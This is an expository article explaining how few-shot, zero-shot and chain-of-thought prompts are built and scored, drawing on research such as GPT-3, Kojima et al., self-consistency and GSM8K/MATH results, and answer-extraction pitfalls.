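# In-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting: how the prompts are built and what each adds to a language model's performance

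## Background: language models, prompts and solved examples

The text given to a language model is called the prompt, and a solved example in the prompt is called an exemplar. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's output on a task when the prompt contains examples of that task, with no change to the model itself. Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to make the model write out the steps of a solution before the answer, usually by giving it exemplars that also show their steps. The text of the steps between a question and its answer is called a rationale. Chain-of-thought prompting began as a kind of in-context learning, although people often contrast the two.

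### How a model reads and writes

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as one that estimates the probability distribution over text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. How the text is divided can matter. In their addition experiments for *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits of every number so that each digit would be a separate token.

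Longer outputs come from repeating this one prediction. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting methods, give the standard formula. For a prompt P and an output made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, it comes to

$$p(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid P) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid P, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

A language model computes the probability of each output token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Anything in the prompt, including solved examples, can therefore affect every token of the output, and a step that the model writes early can change the answer it gives later.

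The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well, and they then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, stress that adding examples to the input improves the model's performance without updating its weights. If the user deletes the examples from the prompt, they no longer have any effect. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights and typically takes thousands of examples or more for each task.

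A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at a time. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 exemplars on a typical task. Context windows have grown a great deal since then, and some models now write single answers many times longer than 2,048 tokens.

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, in one forward pass (one run through its layers), because they all exist before it starts. It generates output tokens one at a time. For each one, it computes the probabilities of the possible next tokens and picks either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and runs another pass. A rationale of a hundred tokens therefore takes about a hundred extra passes when the model writes it, whereas a rationale of the same length in an exemplar only makes the prompt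 longer. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, so, as Nye and colleagues point out, a model that has to answer at once cannot do more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one.

Test time is when a trained model is used. Test-time performance is how well the model does on problems held back from its training, usually measured by accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. Test-time compute is the amount of calculation used to answer. Exemplars add to it by lengthening the prompt, and written-out steps add to it by lengthening the output. More test-time compute does not always raise accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), one model wrote many candidate solutions to each problem and a second model, the verifier, chose among them. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then began to fall, apparently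 because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier misjudged as correct.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model has been trained only to predict text. It treats a prompt as the beginning of a document and continues it, so it may well follow a bare question with another question. Exemplars help by showing what sort of document this is. Instructions also have some effect on base models, as *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) notes. For example, the original GPT-3 was a base model, and its makers could prompt it with a line such as "Translate English to French".

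An instruction-tuned model has had further training on tasks phrased as requests. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case, FLAN, in which researchers tuned a model of 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets that they had rewritten as instructions. The tuned model did better both with exemplars and without them. This makes early prompting experiments harder to interpret, because some used base models, some used tuned ones and some used both. Kojima and colleagues, for instance, ran most of their tests on text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3.

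A reasoning model has had further training to write a long rationale, its reasoning trace, before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a base model and a short template that asked for reasoning first and an answer second, each between its own pair of markers. For every training question the model wrote 16 outputs. A simple program then gave each output a reward r for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format. The training compared each output with the others in its group:

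$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the size of the group and std the standard deviation. Outputs with a positive A became more probable and outputs with a negative A less so. No person and no program graded the steps themselves. Even so, the traces grew during training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with passages in which the model checked its work or tried another approach.

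This first version, R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main R1 model, the researchers therefore began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language. They say they relied on reinforcement learning (training by reward) because they hypothesized at the outset that a model which imitates human reasoning can do no better than the human examples allow. R1-Zero's success is consistent with that hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

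### GSM8K and MATH

Most of the experiments on exemplars and rationales use one or both of two collections of math problems. Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K in October 2021. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, with about 1,000 in the test set. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver must find how many each person gets. The written solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6.

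*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom has six marbles, three of them yellow and identical and the others red, green and blue, and the task is to find how many different groups of two he can choose. He can choose two yellows, which is one group, or two different colours out of four, which is six more, so the answer is 7.

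Both datasets suit the study of rationales because their solutions are fairly long, while the final answers are short enough for a script to check. The rule the script uses to find the answer in the model's output is called answer extraction. MATH makes extraction easy by putting final answers in a box. Every problem also comes with a worked solution, so experimenters can take exemplars from the training portion.

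In 2021, the MATH and GSM8K benchmarks both looked likely to stay hard for a long time. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the MATH problems. In a small trial on 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who did not much like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from the trend at the time and estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. Cobbe and colleagues similarly estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ weights to reach 80% on GSM8K by fine-tuning alone.

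OpenAI's GPT-4 has since scored 92% on GSM8K, and leading models had passed 90% on MATH by 2024, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. In January 2026 the top three models on Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a 500-problem selection from MATH, scored between 96.0% and 96.4%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. By May 2026 leading models were also scoring near the maximum on many of the classic reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). These high scores make GSM8K and MATH less useful for comparing prompts today. If a model already gets 96% of the problems right, no exemplar can add more than four points. Some of the remaining errors may also be due to faulty problems, since Cobbe and colleagues'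 estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems in GSM8K are seriously faulty does not rule them out. The large differences between prompts come mostly from older or smaller models.

### From training data to prompts and back

Researchers trained models on rationales before anyone put them in prompts. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, wanted a system that could solve multiple-choice algebra problems. Learning the right sequence of operations from questions and answers alone was too hard because there are too many possible sequences. So they collected about 100,000 problems with "answer rationales", which are explanations in ordinary language mixed with algebra, and trained a model to write the rationale before choosing an option. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues similarly fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the written solutions in GSM8K.

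The other line of work began with GPT-3 in 2020. Brown and colleagues showed that a user could specify a task by placing a few solved examples in the prompt, and their terms are still used. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has a handful or a few dozen. The term "many-shot", for prompts with dozens to thousands of examples, came later, along with longer context windows. For problems with a question and an answer, each example normally gave only the question and the answer.

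In late 2021, Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the final answer. To add 29 and 57, the model would write that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 plus 5 plus the carry gives 8, before giving the answer, 86. Most of their models learned this by fine-tuning. In a couple of experiments, they instead kept the weights fixed and put a few examples with scratchpads into the prompt, which is essentially the method now called few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

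In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name "chain-of-thought prompting" for a method it presented as a combination of two older ideas, training on rationales and few-shot prompting. Training on rationales requires a large and expensive set of them, and ordinary few-shot prompts worked poorly on problems that require reasoning. The new prompts contained only a few rationales that the researchers wrote themselves, and were used with large general-purpose models without further training. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues removed the solved examples as well. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its own rationale.

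From late 2024, developers returned to training models to write rationales. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. These models write out their reasoning steps whether or not the user asks for them.

### What counts as in-context learning

The term "in-context learning" has a broad and a narrow sense, which causes much of the confusion about how it differs from chain-of-thought. Brown and colleagues defined it broadly, as a model working from a "natural language instruction and/or a few demonstrations of the task", but elsewhere in the same paper they seem to reserve it for prompts with examples. Schulhoff and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and chose the broad sense, while Dong and colleagues chose the narrow one, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt.

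Lampinen and colleagues define in-context learning much more broadly than either. For them, any task in which earlier text helps a model predict later text involves a kind of in-context learning, and few-shot prompting is a small part of it. Even working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" would qualify. This definition is useful for thinking about where the ability comes from, but it is too broad for comparing prompts because it covers almost everything a language model does.

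The word "learning" is contentious too. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns something new from its exemplars or just recognises a task from its training.

Few-shot chain-of-thought is in-context learning under all of these definitions. Kojima and colleagues call it "an instance of few-shot prompting", and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as an extension of in-context learning that inserts reasoning between the input and output of each example. Only zero-shot chain-of-thought is borderline, since it qualifies if an instruction is enough but not if examples are required. People who write about in-context learning "versus" chain-of-thought are therefore comparing two kinds of exemplar. Answer-only exemplars contain a question and its answer, and "in-context learning" in these comparisons is shorthand for prompting with them. Rationale exemplars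 also include the steps between the question and the answer.

Even this comparison changes two things at once. Rationale exemplars put more information into the prompt, and they also lead the model to write steps of its own before it answers, where answer-only exemplars lead to direct answering, with no steps at all. The prompts without exemplars help to pull these apart, and Kojima and colleagues set all four side by side:

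| | Model answers directly | Model writes steps first |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | Zero-shot prompt | Zero-shot chain-of-thought |
| A few exemplars | Few-shot prompt with answer-only exemplars | Few-shot chain-of-thought, with rationale exemplars |

Moving down the left-hand column adds only examples, while moving across the top row adds written-out steps and requires one short instruction.

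## How the two kinds of prompt are built

A short program builds each few-shot prompt as a single text. It formats k exemplars the same way, joins them and adds the question for the model to answer. The model continues the text until it meets a stopping condition, and a script looks for the final answer in the continuation. These steps are the same for answer-only exemplars and rationale exemplars, but rationales make the prompt longer. They also lead the model to write its own steps, which affects when the output should stop and how easily a script can score it.

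### Assembling the text

The program first needs exemplars. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand and used the same eight for every math test with free-form answers. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of one of those tests, instead draws ten solved problems at random by default. Other methods pick different exemplars for each question.

Each exemplar then goes into a template, a layout with slots for its parts. One of the most common, according to Schulhoff and colleagues, puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the answer. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Prompting via Dynamic In-Context Learning*, describe the template as a function T that turns a question x and its answer y into a piece of text. With ⊕ for joining pieces of text, the whole prompt is

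$$P = m \oplus T(x_1,y_1) \oplus \dots \oplus T(x_k,y_k) \oplus T(x,\,\cdot\,)$$

Here m is an optional instruction, x is the new question, and the dot marks where the template stops. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) leaves the end of the prompt open in the same way. The model completes the pattern by supplying the answer. For rationale exemplars the template has a third slot, T(xᵢ, rᵢ, yᵢ). It still stops directly after the new question, so the model must supply both a rationale and an answer.

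A separator, often a blank line, goes between the exemplars. After finishing its answer, a base model may go on to write another question in the same layout, so the program can stop generation when the model writes the separator, the next "Q:" or a word chosen to mark the end. *Reprompting* (Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic, 2024) used the word "END".

### The rationale as a hidden variable

For answer-only exemplars, write D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)}. The model's prediction for a new question x is then p(y | x, D), the probability of each possible answer given the question and the exemplars. For rationale exemplars, D = {(x₁, r₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, rₖ, yₖ)}, and the model produces a rationale and an answer together:

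$$p(r,y \mid x,D) = p(r \mid x,D)\; p(y \mid x,r,D)$$

This equation splits the product of token probabilities in two after the last token of the rationale, which requires no assumption about how the model reasons. The second factor is conditioned on r, so the answer depends on the steps the model has just written. If the exemplars put the rationale after the answer, the product becomes p(y | x, D) p(r | x, y, D), and the model writes its steps too late to affect its answer.

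Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, treat the rationale as a hidden variable. A user who wants only the answer doesn't care which rationale led to it, so the full probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x,D) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x,D)\; p(y \mid x,r,D)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²⁸² possible rationales of 60 tokens. Greedy decoding generates only one rationale and the answer that follows it, so it replaces the sum with a single term.

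A single rationale can lead to a different answer from the one with the highest total probability across all rationales. Suppose a model could write only three rationales for a problem. The first has probability 0.4 and leads to the answer 27. The other two have probability 0.3 each and both lead to 9. If greedy decoding follows the first, it outputs 27, even though 9 has a total probability of 0.6.

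### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a simple way to approximate the sum. They ran the same few-shot chain-of-thought prompt many times, with random sampling instead of greedy decoding, and took the answer that came up most often. *Foundations of Large Language Models* gives a formula that makes the role of answer extraction explicit. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has it, for N sampled outputs ŷ¹ to ŷᴺ,

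$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\text{Extract}(\hat y^{\,j}) = a\big)$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the extracted answer is a and 0 otherwise. In the three-rationale example, about 60% of the samples would end in 9, so 9 would very probably win the vote. The share of samples that end in an answer estimates that answer's total probability, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points for 40 samples and a true probability of 0.6.

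On GSM8K, the vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The gain was much smaller for UL2-20B, the weakest model that Wang and colleagues tested, which went from 4.1% to 7.3%. They attribute the gains from voting to correct rationales tending to agree on an answer while incorrect ones lead to different answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one, the vote selects the wrong answer.

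They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the output it came from. This did much worse, at 59.9%, but correcting the probability for the output's length raised the result to 74.1%. The poor result without the correction makes sense because probable rationales already turn up more often among the samples, so weighting them by probability counts their probability twice.

The match with the sum is also approximate because, for PaLM, Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens more probable still, and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each position. The vote therefore estimates the sum for a somewhat sharpened version of the model. Voting also requires answers that a script can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it can't be used directly for essays.

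Self-consistency works without exemplars. Kojima and colleagues report that it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1% with zero-shot chain-of-thought. However, it requires rationales, or at least some hidden variable to average over. When the model answers directly with a single token, greedy decoding already picks the most probable answer, so a vote over many samples can only approximate the same choice.

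### Two switches and five conditions

Kojima and colleagues compared four conditions, which differ in what the exemplars contain and whether the model writes a rationale before it answers. The table adds a mixed case and gives a symbol for the accuracy in each condition. The subscript shows what the exemplars contain (0 for no exemplars, A for answers only, R for rationales), and a prime means that the model writes a rationale first. The last two columns give token counts, assuming 45 tokens for a question, 60 for a rationale, 5 for an answer, and eight exemplars in the conditions that use them.

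| Condition | Exemplars contain | Model writes a rationale first | Accuracy | Tokens in | Tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct | No exemplars | No | S₀ | 45 | 5 |
| Few-shot direct | Questions and answers | No | S_A | 445 | 5 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | No exemplars | Yes | S′₀ | 45 | 65 |
| Mixed case | Questions and answers | Yes | S′_A | 445 | 65 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Questions, rationales and answers | Yes | S′_R | 925 | 65 |

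In the mixed case, the exemplars show only questions and answers, but the model must still reason before it answers. An ordinary model needs an instruction to do this, and the instruction conflicts with the pattern in the exemplars. A reasoning model reasons by default, so it doesn't need the instruction.

A version of the problem Wei and colleagues used to introduce their method shows the differences. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The exemplar is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. Each prompt has only one exemplar to save space, and the outputs show what a correct response would look like.

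| Condition | Prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct | Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many has it now? Answer: The answer is | 9. |
| Few-shot direct | Question: Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? Answer: The answer is 11. Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many has it now? Answer: | The answer is 9. |
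| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many has it now? Answer: Let's think step by step. | 23 − 20 leaves 3 apples, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |
| Mixed case | Question: Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? Answer: The answer is 11. Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many has it now? Answer: Let's think step by step. | 23 − 20 leaves 3 apples, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |
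| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Question: Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? Answer: 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many has it now? Answer: | 23 − 20 leaves 3 apples, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

In the original illustration, the model gave 27 after the answer-only exemplar and 9 after the rationale exemplar.

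A prompt can also include examples with written-out reasoning but ask the model for only the answer. The prompts in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) contain three worked examples that spell out every step of a puzzle about swapping letters between boxes. In one condition, the model writes all the steps for a new puzzle, and in another, it must output only the answer line. The answer-only condition measures how much the steps in the examples help a model that can't write its own.

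An instruction-tuned model may well explain its reasoning even when the user wants only a number. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured where the answer appeared in each output and checked that its direct prompts, which request the answer without reasoning, produced it early.

### Splitting the gain

The accuracies in the table give a definition for each part of the gain. The gain from exemplars alone is S_A − S₀, and the gain from written-out steps alone is S′₀ − S₀. If the two switches worked independently, using both would add the two gains together. The interaction is the amount by which the result differs from that:

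$$I = S'_A - S'_0 - S_A + S_0$$

A positive I means that answer-only exemplars help more when the model also writes steps. One more difference, S′_R − S′_A, is the gain from putting rationales into the exemplars when the model would write steps anyway. The four parts add up exactly to the whole gain of few-shot chain-of-thought over a bare question:

$$S'_R - S_0 = (S_A - S_0) + (S'_0 - S_0) + I + (S'_R - S'_A)$$

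Kojima and colleagues measured four of the five accuracies on GSM8K with text-davinci-002, using eight exemplars in the few-shot prompts. Zero-shot direct answering scored 10.4%, few-shot direct answering 15.6%, zero-shot chain-of-thought 40.7% and few-shot chain-of-thought 48.7%. Of the total gain of 38.3 points, exemplars alone account for 5.2 and written-out steps alone for 30.3. The remaining 2.8 points are the sum of the interaction and the gain from rationales in the exemplars. These two parts can't be separated without the mixed case, and they could be large and of opposite sign.

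The remainder also depends on the test. On MultiArith, a set of easier word problems, the same calculation gives −1.8 points. This may be partly because few-shot chain-of-thought scored 93.0% there, which left little room for the gains to add up.

Papers measure the gain from chain-of-thought prompting in different ways. Wei and colleagues compared few-shot chain-of-thought with few-shot direct answering, S′_R − S_A, whereas Sprague and colleagues compared the two zero-shot conditions, S′₀ − S₀, in their main experiments. Kojima and colleagues' GSM8K scores give a gain of 33.1 points by the first definition and 30.3 by the second. These figures are close, but the two definitions can give quite different results when exemplars have a large effect on their own, or when they add nothing to a model that already reasons well.

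### What the extra tokens cost

The token counts in the table depend on the number of examples, k, and the lengths in tokens of a question, q, a rationale, r, and an answer, a. For few-shot direct answering, the input is k(q + a) + q tokens and the output is a. For few-shot chain-of-thought, the input is k(q + r + a) + q tokens and the output is r + a. With the lengths assumed above, direct answering has 8 × 50 + 45 = 445 input tokens and 5 output tokens, while chain-of-thought has 8 × 110 + 45 = 925 input tokens and 65 output tokens. The counts leave out labels, separators and instructions, which add a few more tokens.

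With few-shot chain-of-thought, the model therefore processes about twice as many input tokens but generates 13 times as many output tokens. The increase in output usually affects speed more, because each output token requires a separate forward pass. Self-consistency multiplies the output again, to 2,600 tokens for 40 samples of 65 tokens each.

Because exemplars with rationales are longer, fewer of them fit in a prompt. GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens would hold 39 answer-only exemplars of this length or 17 with rationales, after allowing for the question and the output. Zhou and colleagues calculate how many exemplars fit by dividing the tokens available for them by the average length of one. A limit of 400 tokens per question allows eight answer-only exemplars but only three with rationales. When the two kinds of prompt are compared at equal k, the rationale prompt therefore has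 more text; matching their lengths instead leaves it with fewer solved problems.

Real outputs are often longer than 65 tokens. In tests reported in Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B generated about 290 tokens on average for a GSM8K problem. Reasoning traces can be longer still, and exemplars may change their length. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) includes one case in which a reasoning model generated 1,088 tokens of reasoning on a competition problem without exemplars and 420 with rationale exemplars, and got the right answer both times.

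### Stopping before the answer

Evaluation programs cap the number of output tokens in case a model never stops. A cap that suits direct answering can sharply lower a chain-of-thought score, because the answer comes after the reasoning. Verma varied only the cap for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. At 8 tokens the model scored 0.08%, since the cap cut off every output. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, with 59.2% of outputs still cut off. At 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%, and larger caps brought no improvement.

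The problem is worse for a model with a separate reasoning segment, because the reasoning counts toward the same token limit. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode with a limit of 256 tokens in total, the model used all of them on reasoning. The average answer length was zero tokens, and accuracy fell to 8.4%. Two conditions with the same limit may therefore leave very different numbers of tokens for the answer.

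### Finding the answer in the output

A script can easily extract the answer when the output is a single number, but a rationale contains many numbers, and the script has to pick the right one. Schulhoff and colleagues note that scripts usually take the first match for a label, but that the last match may be better when the model has written out its reasoning.

A fixed phrase makes the answer easier to find in the model's output. Exemplars that end with a sentence like "The answer is 11." lead the model to end the same way, and Wang and colleagues' script takes the first number after "The answer is". Kojima and colleagues used the same rule for their few-shot prompts. Where the phrase was missing, they searched backwards from the end of the output for an answer in the right format.

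Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts have no exemplars to set the answer format, so Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice. The first run produced a rationale. For the second, they gave the model the question and its rationale, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in its output, so they recorded "probably 375 and 376" as 375.

Their results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, show how much the closing phrase can matter. Zero-shot direct answering scored 12.7% with a phrase adapted to the answer format and 54.3% with plain "The answer is". Guessing yes or no would score far higher than 12.7%, which suggests that the script could not read most of the outputs as either answer. Zero-shot chain-of-thought scored 54.8% with the adapted phrase and 52.3% with the plain one. Written-out steps thus appear to raise the score by 42 points with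 the adapted phrase and lower it by 2 with the plain one.

The rule used to extract the answer can change the score a great deal, even when the outputs are the same. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K outputs with three rules. Taking the last number in the output gave 90.37%. Taking the number after four hash signs, the marker used in GSM8K's own solutions, gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equals sign gave only 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

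The last-number rule can also pick the wrong number. One model tested in *zip2zip++* (2026) gave its answer and then started an unrelated problem in 275 of 1,319 outputs. It scored 49% when graded on the last number and 66% when graded on the marked one. A model in *vSkipper* (2026) added a line giving its confidence as 95%, and the script recorded 95 as the answer. The rule that required a marker, however, failed when a dollar sign came between the marker and the number.

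Many scripts therefore try several rules in order. Both of these studies take the marked number if there is one and the last number otherwise. The script in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks first for the hash marker, then for a boxed answer, then for "the answer is" and then for the last number. It found something in over 99.9% of GSM8K outputs, though not necessarily the right number. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), a rule that required "The answer is" found no answer in 227 to 266 test outputs, depending on the version of the model, while the last-number rule failed on at most one. The study warns, however, that the last number may be an intermediate result.

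The script then checks whether the extracted answer equals the correct one. For GSM8K, it may only need to remove commas and currency signs first. MATH answers can be fractions or algebraic expressions, and the evaluation in *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a tool called Math-Verify, which puts an answer into a standard form and parses it with algebra software. Differences in number formats between languages can also cause errors. A script described in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it would turn a German "1.000", meaning one thousand, into 1.

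These errors rarely affect every condition equally. Exemplars show the model the format that the script expects, so some of the measured gain from exemplars may come from easier extraction. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports such an error in common GSM8K scripts. Sprague and colleagues adapted their extraction rules to each model and dataset and checked that few outputs remained unreadable. This gives a better comparison than one rigid rule.

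### Chat messages, boxes and reasoning segments

Chat models take a list of messages instead of one continuous text, and there are two ways to give them exemplars. The first is to put all of them in a single user message. For example, EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, introduces the exemplars with a line saying they show how to solve similar problems, then gives the new question and an instruction to reason step by step. The second is to present each exemplar as an earlier exchange, with the question as a user message and the answer as the model's reply. The exemplar answers then look like the model's own previous outputs, and the new question is in the same position as the exemplar questions.

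The chat format can interfere with one method of scoring direct answers on multiple-choice tests. Instead of having the model write an answer, a script compares the probabilities of the answer letters as the next token and picks the highest. Verma used this method to test Qwen3-14B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The model scored 21.1% when the prompt used the chat format and between 75.2% and 77.2% in three other set-ups. In the chat format, the script was reading the probabilities at a position where the model would not normally put its answer letter. A comparison that scored direct answers this way but read rationales in full would greatly exaggerate the gain from reasoning.

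Current templates often include an instruction to put the answer in a box with LaTeX's \boxed command, the format used in the MATH dataset. EvalScope uses a box for GSM8K as well. The Inspect Evals prompt instead calls for a last line beginning with "ANSWER:" and tells the model that it need not use a box. Either format works if the scoring script is written to extract it. Any exemplars should end in the format that the instruction requests, because otherwise the prompt gives the model two different formats.

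A prompt can also combine an instruction with rationale exemplars. Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the start of each exemplar's answer and scored 51.5% on GSM8K, against 48.7% without it, but the change made almost no difference on MultiArith. The few-shot template in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) combines the same sentence with rationales and boxed answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explicit instructions to reason later replaced exemplars with reasoning. When a study uses both an instruction and exemplars, its few-shot chain-of-thought score includes the effect of the instruction, so a fair zero-shot baseline needs the same instruction.

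A reasoning model's output has separate segments for the reasoning trace and the final response, so an exemplar's rationale can go in either. In the response, it looks like an ordinary worked solution. If the software allows it, the user can instead put the rationale in the reasoning segment, where the model writes its own trace. But some chat formats delete the reasoning from earlier exchanges, which would remove the rationale before the model processed it. The user can also leave the rationale out, which gives the mixed case.

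Space also limits the number of exemplars when the rationales are reasoning traces. Cheng and colleagues used four DeepSeek-R1 responses as exemplars, instead of the usual eight, because the responses were so long.

The script also has to treat the two segments differently, because a trace may contain candidate answers that the model considers and rejects. *GEMS* (2026) therefore removes the reasoning segment before searching for the answer, and its researchers checked by hand every output the script had marked wrong. The widely used evaluation software lm-eval has had an option to strip reasoning traces since July 2025, according to the notes for EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026).

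## What examples without reasoning add

An answer-only exemplar gives the model several kinds of information. Suppose each exemplar pairs a film review with the word "positive" or "negative". The pair shows the model the output format, the possible answers and the kind of text it will have to judge. It also shows which label this review gets, which is evidence about how inputs map to answers. Learning from examples normally means learning this mapping. The other information could help a model that already knows how to judge reviews and only needs to identify the task.

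GPT-3's scores from 2020 show how much exemplars help, but not why. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, Brown and colleagues report 64.3% accuracy with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one exemplar and 71.2% with as many as the context window would hold. On CoQA, a set of linked questions about a passage, the corresponding F1 scores, which measure overlap with the reference answer, were 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0. The first exemplar produced more than half of the gain on both tests.

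The exemplars probably showed GPT-3 what kind of answer to give rather than supplying missing facts, since the answer to one trivia question rarely helps with the next. Brown and colleagues call some zero-shot prompts "unfairly hard" because the expected answer is unclear without an example. An instruction to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, for instance, doesn't specify what the table should contain. But they also found that few-shot accuracy, averaged over 42 benchmarks, rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy. They suggest that larger models may be better at learning from the prompt.

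### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models use the mapping by replacing the correct label in every exemplar with one drawn at random from the possible labels. They tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion weights on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, though they ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt had 16 exemplars. They used every model with both a direct method, which compares the probabilities of the possible labels after the question, and a channel method, which compares the probabilities of the question after each label.

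Random labels lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In some set-ups, prompts with only wrong labels kept 92% to 100% of the improvement from correct exemplars. The exception was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when all the labels were wrong.

Damaging the other kinds of information lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the questions in the exemplars with sentences from an unrelated source, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. Under the channel method they fell by at most 2 points, presumably because the model doesn't have to produce a label. Random words as labels still worked better than no labels, so the pattern of question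 followed by answer also helps. These results suggest that exemplars mainly help the model identify the task, which it then does using what it learned in training.

There are two reasons for caution. A random label is often correct by chance, half the time when there are two options. Some of the models also scored no better than guessing on many of the datasets, so bad labels could not lower their scores there.

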